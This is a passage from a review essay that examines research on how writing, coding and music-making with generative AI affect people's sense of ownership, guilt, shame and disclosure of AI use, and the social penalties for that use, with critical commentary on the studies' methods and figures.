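*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a poster at a psychology convention, compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 people. AI use reduced both psychological ownership and the sense that the work was meaningful, and both effects were weaker among people who were highly satisfied with their jobs. The sample is larger than in any of the experiments with students, but the poster deserves less weight because its abstract is only three sentences long and gives no effect sizes. Satisfied people may also have more interesting jobs or more control over how they use AI, and either of these, rather than satisfaction itself, could protect their sense of ownership.

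The other source points in the opposite direction. Raichura, Hadjikhani and Elkin (*PRISM*) surveyed 246 students at one Californian high school about AI and their writing. Students who used AI more often had a stronger sense of authorship over AI-assisted work (a correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also rated themselves as less creative (−0.30). Both relationships remained after the researchers allowed for grade, gender, writing ability and some other differences between students.

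This contradicts the experiments less directly than it seems to. The survey compared students with each other, and no one compared their AI-assisted work with work they had done alone. A student could feel less ownership of essays they write with AI than of essays they write alone, and still feel more ownership of the AI-assisted ones than a classmate who disapproves of using AI does. Students who think AI-assisted work is still theirs may also be more willing to use AI, or those who use it a lot may come to think the work is theirs because thinking otherwise is uncomfortable.

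In the survey, 76 students who hardly ever used AI rated their sense of authorship at an average of 1.80 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among the heaviest users. Many of the 76 had little or no AI-assisted work to judge, so their ratings probably reflect their opinion of the practice. Even so, the survey is a warning against assuming that regular users feel detached from their own work. The students had decided for themselves whether to use AI, unlike people in experiments, who use a chatbot because a researcher tells them to.

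### How big is a one-point drop?

Suppose people rate their ownership at 5 on average when they work alone and at 4 when they use AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The one-point drop is 17% of the scale's six-point range and 20% of the starting average, so a press release could correctly use either figure.

The second figure also depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If they had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the averages would have been 4 and 3, and the drop would have been 25% of the starting average, even though participants had given the same answers.

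A percentage means little without the scale and the starting point. Penn State's press release reported a fall of "nearly 20%" but gave neither the scale nor the averages. HR Dive, a trade publication for human resources staff, rounded the figure to 20%. On a seven-point scale with a starting average of 5, that would be a fall of about one point, similar to the drop in *Who Owns the Text?*. On a five-point scale with a starting average of 4, it would be about 0.8 points.

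Researchers often prefer the effect size d, which divides the gap by the standard deviation, so renumbering the scale doesn't change it. One drawback is that d depends on how much people differ. A one-point drop gives a d of 1 if the standard deviation is one point, but only 0.5 if it is two. The next table shows the same results expressed in two ways.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Drop as share of range | Drop as share of starting average |
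|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Gero: one statement, 1 to 5 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 68% | 58% |
| Bergh and Vassar: four statements, 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 2.92 | 35% | 32% |
| Bergh and Vassar: percentage of code | 81% | 45% | 36% | 45% |

The programming students appear in two rows, both describing the same people on the same afternoon. ChatGPT cut their sense of ownership by 32% in one row and 45% in the other, but in standard deviations the two gaps are almost identical, at 1.11 and 1.05.

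The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Ownership was lower with AI in all of these experiments, whether people were writing paragraphs, solving problems or programming, and whether researchers measured it with single statements, longer scales or percentages. Experiments that find no difference are harder to publish, so a few may be missing, but it would take many to cancel gaps this large. The experiments were all short, and the researchers set the tasks, so they are weak evidence about how AI affects ownership of a novel or a product that someone has worked on for a year.

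The loss of ownership varies with the task, even when people are asked nearly the same question. The programming students who used ChatGPT said on average that 45% of the work was theirs, while the essay writers said about 74% in their first session and more in their second. Both groups were small, and one answered with a slider while the other answered in conversation. But they also used the chatbot differently. About half of the programmers had ChatGPT write the solution for them, whereas a third of the essay writers valued it mainly for help with language, and one said that apart from grammar checking, "everything else came from the brain".

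## What makes the loss larger or smaller?

The programmers and the essay writers chose how to use ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed in more than what they used it for. Some researchers instead assign participants a way to use AI. They might let one group use it only for planning and another only for drafting, then compare how much each group feels the result is theirs. Changing how people use AI affects their control over the work, their knowledge of it or their investment in it.

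### Planning, drafting or revising

In *From Planning To Revision*, 253 people each outlined, drafted and revised a short essay. One group worked alone, and each of the others had AI help at only one stage. In the drafting group, the AI turned people's own outlines into finished essays. Help at any stage lowered people's sense of ownership, but planning help lowered it only slightly, and AI drafting lowered it most. The drop for AI drafts was 1.65 points, according to an online summary of the study.

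*Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training page about writing with AI, reports that people in the drafting group credited the AI with 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas, even though the outline was theirs and they had controlled the plan. An outline leaves more ideas undecided than it seems to. Someone who writes "uniforms save money" leaves the AI to decide whose money, how much and compared with what.

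Planning help may have reduced ownership only slightly because it contributed little to the essays. According to the online summary, people often ignored the AI's planning suggestions or found them redundant. On a nine-point scale, the essays averaged 5.69 without AI, 5.85 with planning help, 5.79 with revision help and 7.27 with an AI draft. The AI draft was the only help that clearly improved the essays, and it also reduced ownership the most. The evidence is limited, however, because the essays had no consequences for the participants and the study measured ownership with a single question.

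*Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it* found much the same pattern among 77 college students who could use ChatGPT as they liked while writing argumentative essays. Those who had it write the whole essay felt less ownership. Students who used it selectively for planning or reviewing felt about as much ownership as those who didn't use it.

The safest stage for AI help may depend on which part of the work a writer cares about. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), one writer said that the core of writing is ideas, so "even if ChatGPT helps organize, the ideas remain mine." Another felt the most ownership "over sentences themselves" but was happy to let AI structure academic writing, which felt less personal. The first writer might hardly mind having AI write a draft from an outline.

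### Who goes first

People in the Munich journalism experiment felt more ownership when they wrote the draft than when the AI did. Other experiments had similar results. In an early one, *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people felt less ownership of both essays and stories when ChatGPT did the main writing than when they wrote alone or with ChatGPT in a supporting role.

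In *Whodunit?*, Sharma and Mehler (2025) had 60 people work on a professional email or a story. People felt more ownership when they started the text and the AI refined it than when the AI wrote the draft, but they were about equally willing to accept the tool either way. A company that only tracks whether its staff like an AI tool could therefore miss a fall in their sense of ownership.

Users of PeerPen, a tool that helps people write supportive replies in online mental health forums, made similar comments in interviews. One felt most secure in their ownership of a reply when they wrote it first and the AI then strengthened it. Another complained, "I thought I was editing a lot of the work done by the AI," and would have preferred the AI to edit theirs. *PeerPen* (2026) suggests that the order of contributions matters more than their proportions. That is hard to establish from a few interviews,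 because whoever writes first usually writes more.

The order also matters when people are only collecting ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim, such as the claim that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after they had thought of three arguments themselves. Those who had to think first felt more ownership and autonomy and produced more ideas.

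However, this experiment also required three unaided ideas from one group and none from the other, so the higher ownership may come from having to contribute something rather than from the order. A study could separate the two explanations by asking everyone for three ideas of their own, either before or after using the AI.

Editing a draft that the AI has already written seems to increase people's sense of ownership less than one might expect. *Ai.llude* (2024), a study of creative writers, found only weak links between rewriting AI text and feeling ownership of the story. In the essay study, people edited AI drafts more than others edited their own prose, but about 90% of the AI's five-word sequences remained. But some of the people Wei and colleagues surveyed said that rewriting had made AI text feel like theirs. They may have rewritten far more thoroughly than people in experiments do.

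### Longer prompts

A prompt can contain a whole plot or just a topic. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) reported the first experiments on how much this difference matters. Thirty-one people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves. For the other three, they wrote prompts of different minimum lengths, and GPT-3.5 wrote the stories. The table gives the averages, with ownership and mental demand on scales from 1 to 7.

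| What the person wrote | Ownership | Minutes spent writing | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

People felt 4.5 points less ownership when they used the shortest prompt than when they wrote the story themselves. A prompt of 50 to 100 words recovered almost half of that loss and took less than half as long as writing the story. The longest prompt recovered a little over 60%, but saved only about a minute. Most people put plot details into their longer prompts, and one said this let them "influence what was on display".

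Joshi and Vogel then tried even longer prompts with 34 new people. Average ownership was 4.69 when prompts had to be at least 150 words, 4.70 at 175 and 4.54 at 200, compared with 6.19 when people wrote the story alone. The benefit levelled off once the prompt was about 75% to 100% as long as the story.

This plateau helps separate the three routes to ownership. People who wrote a story-length prompt invested nearly as much as people who wrote the story. They worked almost as long and found it about as demanding, but their sense of ownership was still about 1.5 points lower. They lacked control over the final wording, because GPT-3.5 rewrote their prompt and they could not edit the result or ask for another version. Chatbot users can normally do both, so their sense of ownership may not level off at the same point.

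### Making short prompts harder to send

Few people write 150-word prompts unless they have a reason to. In a third experiment, Joshi and Vogel changed the send button so that people with short prompts had to hold it down, for up to 20 seconds in one version and up to 60 in another. Prompts averaged about 75 words with either delay, compared with 35 with an ordinary button. Most people, though, wrote either very short prompts or very long ones. One participant explained that holding the button took far less time and effort than writing the stories would have.

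That experiment did not measure ownership, but *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) did. It compared an ordinary button with the 60-second button and with a slider that people had to move up and down repeatedly. Someone who typed only 15 words had to hold the button for 54 seconds or move the slider 203 times.

The 29 participants' median ownership score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28 with the ordinary button, 41 with the delay and 48 with the slider. Median effort rose from 4 to 20 with either the delay or the slider, while median frustration rose from 1 to 10 with the delay and to 6 with the slider. Effort and frustration were still low, but outside an experiment, people can switch to another tool if they find one annoying.

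With each device, 55% of people sent a prompt exactly as long as the one they had first tried to send. A few of them had already written enough to avoid the penalty, but most put up with it. Prompt length was only weakly related to ownership, while effort and mental demand were more closely related to it. One participant said that moving the slider "felt like work" and created a slightly deeper connection to the story "since I sort of had to work for it".

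Moving a slider 200 times adds nothing to a story, so if it makes the story feel more personal, effort can produce some sense of ownership without control or knowledge, much as in the IKEA experiments. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase could also come from practice or from coming to enjoy the task.

In a follow-up, 30 other people saw AI-generated questions suggesting details they could add, such as how the characters' relationship affected the plot. With the delay or slider, the median prompt grew to at least 150 words. Ownership was not significantly higher than in the first group, which had no suggestions, but a comparison with about 30 people in each group could easily miss a modest benefit.

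Chen and Gero tested six deliberately awkward chatbots, and the ones that made people write or reason for themselves raised ownership most. One, called Elenchus, made users develop the substance of their answers. As one user said, "you do almost all the reflection yourself." Another chatbot locked people out for a time, and one participant responded, "I just wrote it myself." The lockout protects ownership by getting people to stop using the chatbot.

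### How much the AI offers, and who asks for it

Short suggestions leave more of the writing to the person. In the cover-letter study by Rismani and colleagues, participants got suggestions shorter than a paragraph and said they felt in control because they still had to do much of the writing. When they accepted too many suggestions, the letter felt less personal. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment in which paragraph-long suggestions lowered people's sense of ownership more than single-sentence suggestions did.

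In another cited study, people felt more ownership when they inserted the AI's suggestions themselves than when the software inserted them automatically. The suggestions are the same in both cases, but people have to decide on each one only when they insert it themselves. This may explain why unrequested help does not always reduce ownership. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), an AI offered ideas without being asked, and many participants still felt like authors because they filtered and edited those ideas. One said, "I had the final say on the ideas".

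In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) gave 50 people descriptions of work with an AI that was either more or less competent and took either more or less initiative. Participants rated how they would see themselves and how colleagues would see them. When the AI took more initiative, participants expected to be less confident in their abilities and less protective of their work. They also expected to feel less accountable for it, but only if the AI was highly competent. This may be because somebody still has to check a less competent AI's work, however much initiative it takes.

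The 50 participants imagined an AI instead of using one, so their answers show what people expect to feel. The questionnaire also counted confidence, territoriality and accountability as parts of ownership. The writers' comments are better evidence about the feeling itself, although the writers used a tool that left the final decision to them.

Questions from an AI can help people steer it before it produces anything. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) tested a Google DeepMind tool that asks users about the image, story or video they are planning and shows its assumptions so that they can correct them. Eight colleagues from the same institution rated the tool's effect from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change. Ratings averaged 4.1 for sense of agency and 3.2 for ownership, but the ownership ratings varied widely.

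Half of the eight participants felt strong ownership. But one felt none, because the tool had offered options to choose between "at every step of the way", and by the end this person no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. Elenchus also questioned its users, but made them supply the answers. Choosing from a menu gives people control over the result without requiring them to come up with ideas, which may be why agency didn't always bring a sense of ownership here. That is only a guess, because the study had so few people and no comparison group.

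### Sounding like the writer

AI text should feel less foreign to writers if the tool imitates their style. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon had 176 people with university degrees write three business texts of at least 200 words each. They wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI persona that acted as a style and tone coach. The AI suggested one sentence at a time, and only when asked. For half of the participants, it also imitated the style of their earlier writing, based on a sample.

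Ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email, on a seven-point scale. Joshi and Vogel asked about the same four topics and found a drop of 4.5 points when people wrote three-word prompts. The amount of AI text probably explains much of the difference, because GPT-3.5 wrote the whole story in Joshi and Vogel's study, while the AI supplied only about 30% of the final words in this one.

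However, each kind of help came with a different writing task. People may feel less attached to a proposal for an imaginary project than to an email, even if they write both alone, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with AI. The design also makes it impossible to tell whether Emma helped. People's sense of ownership fell slightly less for the cover letter than for the proposal, but that may be because a letter about oneself feels more personal.

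The test of style matching is easier to interpret, because the researchers assigned people to it at random and both groups did the same tasks. Style matching raised ownership by 0.43 points, between two-fifths and half of the drop. Without it, Emma tended to suggest phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", which any applicant could have written. People with matched suggestions felt more ownership even though they used about five percentage points more AI text. Part of the benefit may come from having supplied the sample, since that meant putting a little effort into the tool.

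In another experiment, personalizing the content of the AI's suggestions, rather than their style, had the opposite effect and lowered people's sense of ownership. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read two articles and wrote an argumentative essay about them. The AI based its suggestions only on passages the person had highlighted for one group, and on the full articles for the other. Ownership averaged 3.72 out of 7 with the personalized suggestions and 4.80 with the general ones.

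The usual theory would predict the opposite, because the personalized group had more control over what the AI worked from and put more time into reading, about nine and a half minutes compared with six and a half in the other group. They also highlighted three times as often, but the researchers concluded that they did this to give the AI material, not to understand the articles. They then did less of the writing themselves. AI text made up 92% of their essays, compared with 71% in the other group, and they made less than a third as many edits.

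The two experiments are compatible if people care more about what ends up in the text than about what they do beforehand. Style matching changed the sentences but barely changed how many came from the AI. Highlighting seems to have encouraged people to let the AI do most of the writing. The professional writers Hwang and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry because they found personalized suggestions too easy to accept.

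### Experts and beginners

Someone who can do a task well has more to lose when AI takes it over. *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) tested this with 162 Chinese university students. Half had at least six years of formal musical training, and half had no more than two. The students had 20 minutes to make a 30-second piece of music on a cyberpunk theme.

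At the lowest level of automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations and the student composed the rest. At the middle level, it produced phrases and rhythms for the student to rework. At the highest, it produced the whole piece, and the student could make one small change. The ownership scale runs from 1 to 7.

| AI automation | Beginners | Trained musicians |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 5.23 |
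| Medium | 4.57 | 4.71 |
| High | 4.03 | 3.82 |

When automation went from low to high, ownership fell by 0.89 points among beginners and by 1.41 among trained musicians. The musicians also reported a larger fall in effort, perhaps because they had more skill to apply when automation was low. This fits the accounts of experienced programmers who felt that a hard-won skill no longer mattered.

The trained students were about 20 years old and not professional composers, so the study provides little evidence about people whose income or reputation depends on music. No participants worked without AI, and commercial music tools usually allow more than one change. It is also unclear how the feelings affect each other. In He's statistical model, lower effort reduces ownership, which then reduces the sense of agency, but Pierce and colleagues would expect a loss of control to come first.

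### What the remedies cost

The best-supported remedy is for users to write the first draft themselves. This worked in the Munich experiment, in Sharma and Mehler's study, and in an experiment with 269 professionals by Lee and colleagues. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of personal goals, also recommends starting from the user's own draft.

Working without AI first uses up some of the time that AI would have saved. In *Timing Matters*, people who had to think of their own ideas first took 711 seconds on average, 24% longer than the 575 seconds taken by those who had the AI throughout. Times varied so much, though, that the gap could be due to chance. People who draft first may also give up some quality. In the essay study, AI help with revising people's own drafts barely raised their marks, while AI drafts raised them a lot. Newer models may be better at improving a rough draft without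 replacing it.

Style matching requires almost nothing from the writer except a sample of earlier work, which some people will not want to share. In one experiment with sentence-length suggestions, it restored up to half of the lost sense of ownership. AI made writing feel easier for those participants, but they spent about as long on the tasks as they did without it.

For someone who wants to save time, a prompt of 50 to 100 words looks better than a longer one. Joshi and Vogel's participants spent an extra four and a half minutes on the longest prompts and gained only 0.67 points of ownership. Buttons and sliders that penalize short prompts also raised ownership, but they were frustrating and didn't get most people to write more. Nobody has shown that a coaching persona helps by itself.

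Few of these experiments tested whether a remedy works better for experts. The music study suggests that leaving people more to do might help experts more. Moving from high to medium automation raised trained musicians' sense of ownership by 0.89 points and beginners' by 0.54.

All of the writing tasks were short, so the remedies may take longer at work. A rough draft of a 200-word essay takes a few minutes, but a rough draft of a long report could take two days, which may be as much time as the chatbot would have saved.

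## Why do people sign AI-assisted work they do not feel is theirs?

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared people's sense of ownership over a text with the name they published it under. In July 2022, 30 people each made four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York and uploaded them to a website that looked like a blog. They wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3, an early GPT model, wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one AI-written postcard, chose another from three versions, and had to accept the third as written.

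The upload form had an empty box for the author. Afterwards, participants marked a point on a line from "me" to "AI" to show whom each text should belong to. They mostly judged that the AI-written postcards belonged to the AI. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 had mentioned the AI in the author box, and most of the others had given just their own name.

Being able to edit 30 words made people feel more in control but didn't significantly change whom they thought the text belonged to. It may have changed how they shared credit. Everyone who credited the AI for an edited postcard also named themselves or "a human", while six of the seven who credited the AI for a postcard they couldn't change named nobody else.

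All the participants had supplied samples of their writing and believed that the AI had learned from them, but the researchers had trained it on the samples for only half of the group. Those participants' postcards resembled their own writing somewhat more, but they felt no more ownership of them, and there was no visible difference in whom they named as author. This is weak evidence, because the study split only 30 people into two groups. By the researchers' calculation, "no difference" in ownership was only about 2.4 times as likely as a difference. A study this small could easily miss a benefit as modest as the one *Who Owns the Text?* found from style matching.

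In December 2022, the same researchers gave 96 other people two finished postcards each. They said that an AI had written one and a ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, though GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose each postcard's author from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and themselves. Seventy-one credited the AI for the postcard it had supposedly written, and 79 credited Sasha for the other. Participants felt slightly more ownership of a text when they thought an AI had written it (d = 0.21).

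A cautious reading of Draxler and colleagues' results is that people treated the AI and Sasha much alike. Their paper concludes that people exploit an AI more readily than they exploit another person, but a gap of eight people is too small to produce the very strong statistical result it reports for that gap.

The design of the form seems to have mattered far more. About 20% of people credited the AI in the earlier experiment, where they had an empty box to fill, and over 70% did in the later one, where a menu listed it as an option. The participants and part of the task also differed, but the menu is the most likely reason for the increase, since it showed people that an AI could count as an author. If so, many of the people who didn't credit the AI in the earlier experiment weren't choosing to hide anything. Even with the menu, people who thought the text belonged more to the AI were only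 a little more likely to credit it (a correlation of 0.24).

### What signing a postcard means

People sign postcards to tell a friend who the card is from, not to certify that they composed every sentence. Several participants saw the AI as a tool that needed no credit, and one said that "we don't mark that we used Word or Google Docs". On this view, someone can sign a text that doesn't feel like theirs without claiming anything false.

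Others had less comfortable reasons, and one thought that friends would "feel offended" if they knew the sender couldn't be bothered to write. Of the first 30 people, 13 said labels on AI-assisted text should be compulsory, and one of them said that otherwise "it feels a bit like cheating". In the later group, 59 of the 96 wanted compulsory labels for AI help and 63 wanted them for human help.

Authors are also responsible for the work, and medical journal editors require them to accept that responsibility and approve the final version. The journal *Nature* discourages or forbids listing a text generator as an author and recommends mentioning it in the methods section instead. A scientist who follows this policy leaves the AI off the list of authors without hiding its use. The postcard form had only an author box, so the experiment can't distinguish people who wanted to conceal the AI from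 people who thought the box was the wrong place to mention it.

People may share credit more readily when a researcher asks them directly, since hardly any of the programming students who used ChatGPT claimed sole authorship. Wei and colleagues found that people's willingness to disclose AI use often had little to do with their pride or sense of ownership, and depended more on their community's norms and on whether they feared losing credit. Someone may therefore also hide the AI's part in work that feels entirely their own.

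### How colleagues judge people who use AI

The fear of losing credit is reasonable. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examines what people expect others to think of them for using AI at work, and whether those expectations are accurate. It reports four experiments with 4,439 people, all preregistered, meaning the hypotheses and methods were recorded in advance. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

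The researchers asked 497 people to imagine doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or a traditional dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. The comparison with other kinds of help matters because asking for any help can look like weakness. The descriptions came in 384 versions that varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, and the penalty was the same throughout. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a 2024 poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll, suggests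 that because AI reduces the effort and ability a task requires, observers infer that the person has less of both.

People rating imaginary employees had nothing to gain from judging well, so the researchers also tested choices that affected people's pay. First, 801 people completed a visual task and said how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as hiring managers, choosing between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. They knew their pay would depend on how well their chosen candidate had performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick daily users.

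In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as handwriting notes, or a digital one, such as sending personalized emails. People who didn't use AI thought candidates who did were lazier and so rated them less suitable for the job, especially when it was manual. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared, and candidates who used AI seemed slightly more suitable. The stigma therefore depends on who is judging and what the work is. All the evaluators were reading about strangers, so it may also be weaker among people who know each other. Reif told Dolan that the experiments can't show what happens when somebody with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI.

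In an experiment with engineers that used a more realistic task, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had reviewers rate an engineer's competence from a piece of code. All the reviewers saw the same code, but those who believed the engineer had used AI rated them 9% less competent on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no such differences. Perhaps reviewers judge people differently when they have real work in front of them, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

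People seem to judge AI use most harshly in personal tasks. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people criticized using AI to write code or organize schedules far less than using it for tasks that bind people together. Everett says that using AI for those tasks "makes people think you care less about the task and what it represents". So someone who uses AI to write a love letter risks seeming less affectionate as well as less hardworking.

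### Disclosing, or risking discovery

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which trust fell whenever somebody disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less for disclosing it. These percentages depend on the rating scale, so they don't show that disclosure reduces trust in designers more than in professors.

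People lost trust in those who disclosed using AI even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked the output. Making disclosure compulsory didn't prevent this either, although a compulsory statement should suggest less about the person who makes it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell because people saw the way of working as less proper, or legitimate. They also found that evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but still lost some.

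Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance by running the text through an AI detector. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* therefore describes a difficult choice, in which people either disclose their AI use and face a backlash or keep quiet and risk exposure.

In everyday messages, the risk of being found out looks small. According to the University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, Zhu and Molnar found that people judge a sender harshly if they know AI wrote the message, but if nobody tells them, they assume a human wrote it and form a good impression. A sender who discloses AI use is sure to make a worse impression, while one who stays silent runs a small risk of making an even worse one if found out. Even someone who sees nothing wrong with using AI can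 therefore be tempted to stay silent.

### Guilt and shame

Many people do feel that something is wrong. In an early account of this feeling, *Exploring the Factors of "AI Guilt" Among Students*, Chan (2024) defined AI guilt as moral discomfort about using AI tools and a sense that relying on them is disingenuous or might look bad to others. Ninety-seven secondary school students answered three open questions about it at an education technology exhibition in Hong Kong.

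The students had several different worries. Some thought they had broken a rule or feared that a teacher would think so. One had used AI to write paragraphs for English assignments and felt that "I was cheating and wasn't learning anything." Another felt guilty when classmates praised work that AI had done. A student who hoped for a career in art feared that AI work wasn't original and that AI might take the job.

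One question asked students to describe a time they had felt guilty about using AI, so the answers can't show how common guilt is. Chan cites a 2024 article by Paulise that reported guilt among 36% of Generation Z members who used tools such as ChatGPT for work. In *Understanding AI guilt*, Chan (2025) then built a questionnaire from the answers of 121 secondary students. It covers the same three themes that Chan had found in the open answers: laziness or inauthenticity, fear of judgement, and doubts about identity and ability.

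Calling all bad feelings about using AI "guilt" could hide differences between them. Psychologists usually say that guilt is about something a person has done, while shame is about what kind of person they are or appear to be. *Emotional Responses to AI Use* (Cipriani, Menicucci and colleagues, 2026) presents a nine-item scale that separately measures AI guilt, AI shame and AI impostor feelings, the sense of being a fraud. People who felt more guilt or felt more like impostors used AI less often, but people who felt more shame used it more often.

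Guilt and shame seem to be different feelings, because people who use AI more report less guilt but more shame. Perhaps people who think using AI is wrong avoid it, while those who depend on it become ashamed of that. Cipriani and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the feelings change how much people use AI or the reverse. Dodson and Henniger (2026), in *Guilt In the Use of Generative AI By University Students*, also found that students at a university in Tennessee who used AI more for schoolwork felt less guilty about it. Those students may have got used to it, or they may never have objected to it.

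### Creative work and "love"

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people feel about their own AI-assisted creations. It reports three experiments with a total of 651 people, who rated past creative works rather than making new ones. Each participant recalled one work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, in random order, and rated both. All participants used AI at least twice a week, so the sample left out people who avoid it.

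The researchers measured authenticity with statements about feeling like oneself, or like someone wearing a "false-face", while creating the work. To measure connection, they adapted a scale about consumer brands, with statements such as "This creation reflects who I am". The adapted scale measures something close to what Polimetla and colleagues call embodiment, but it isn't a full measure of psychological ownership. Each pair in the table gives the average for work people made alone, then for work they made with AI, on scales from 1 to 7.

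| Rating | 201 US adults | 250 UK adults | 200 US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.14, 4.95 | 6.21, 4.97 | 6.15, 5.30 |
| Connection to the work | 5.77, 4.45 | 5.43, 4.15 | Not measured |
| Guilt | 1.48, 2.16 | 1.41, 1.84 | Not measured |
| Shame | 1.55, 1.99 | 1.40, 1.66 | Not measured |
| Disgust | Not measured | 1.29, 1.57 | Not measured |
| Love in the work | Not measured | 5.60, 3.92 | 5.81, 4.69 |

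Ratings of authenticity and connection fell by more than a point in the first two experiments, but the typical rating for AI-assisted work was still above the middle of the scale. Ratings of guilt, shame and disgust rose by much less and stayed near the bottom of the scale. People also reported fewer positive feelings about AI-assisted work, were less intrinsically motivated to make it and thought it was less creative.

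In the first experiment, negative feelings as a whole did not rise significantly. Guilt and shame stood out only when the researchers looked at individual emotions. They then preregistered the second experiment and measured guilt, shame and disgust with three statements each. All three were higher for AI-assisted work, which makes the result more convincing, but an average guilt rating of 1.84 means that most people felt little or none. Carson and colleagues call these feelings the "existential ick", a name that suggests stronger feelings than the scores show.

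Researchers propose that AI-assisted work feels less authentic because people believe it contains less of their love. The idea comes from earlier research in which shoppers found handmade goods more attractive partly because they believed the goods contained the maker's love. In the UK experiment, ratings of love accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. When the statistical model also included effort, quality, uniqueness and expensiveness, love still accounted for about 41%, far more than any other factor.

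Like the earlier mediation results, this can't show which feeling came first. People who feel that a poem expresses them will probably also say that it contains their love, whatever made them feel that way. The third experiment was designed to change love directly. After participants recalled the work they had made alone, half read a passage about the passion that goes into creating and wrote about the parts they had felt passionate about. The others read that creating can be routine and wrote about the parts they had not felt passionate about. Love averaged 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, and authenticity averaged 6.19 and 6.10, but neither difference was significant.

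Carson and colleagues suggest that people's love for their own creations may be hard to change, and note that the scores had little room to rise. Both could be true, but love's causal role remains untested. The ratings in the third experiment did show the same statistical pattern as those in the UK.

A simpler explanation for the results is effort justification. As in the IKEA experiments, people may value work by the effort they put into it, and AI-assisted work took less. To test this, the researchers controlled for the effort people said each work in the UK experiment had taken. The gaps in authenticity, connection, love, uniqueness and positive feelings remained. The gaps in intrinsic motivation and quality disappeared, and people judged AI-assisted work to be worth more, not less. The paper doesn't list guilt, shame and disgust among the gaps that remained, but its discussion implies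 that they did.

Carson and colleagues say that this rules out effort justification. It is evidence against that explanation, but people rated their effort from memory, using a few statements. Any effort the ratings missed would still be inseparable from the effect of AI.

A bigger problem is that people chose which works to describe. In the UK experiment, 59 people recalled a craft, hobby or do-it-yourself project they had made alone, but only 25 recalled one they had made with AI. People may well put more love into a scarf for a friend than into a logo, with or without AI. They may also have used AI for projects they already cared less about, much as the people Wei and colleagues surveyed used it for routine emails. People who said AI had played a more central role felt only slightly less authentic (a correlation of −0.13). Carson and colleagues take this to mean that any AI use makes work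 feel less authentic. But in experiments where people wrote with AI instead of recalling past work, the amount of help made a large difference to ownership, so the weak correlation may instead mean that the gap comes partly from which works people chose.

### Would openness remove the guilt?

Some guilt about AI could be guilt about pretending. Hass and colleagues tested this in five experiments where people imagined sending a personal message to somebody they knew. People felt guiltier when they imagined using AI to write a love letter, a birthday card or an email of appreciation than when they imagined writing it themselves (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026, *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*).

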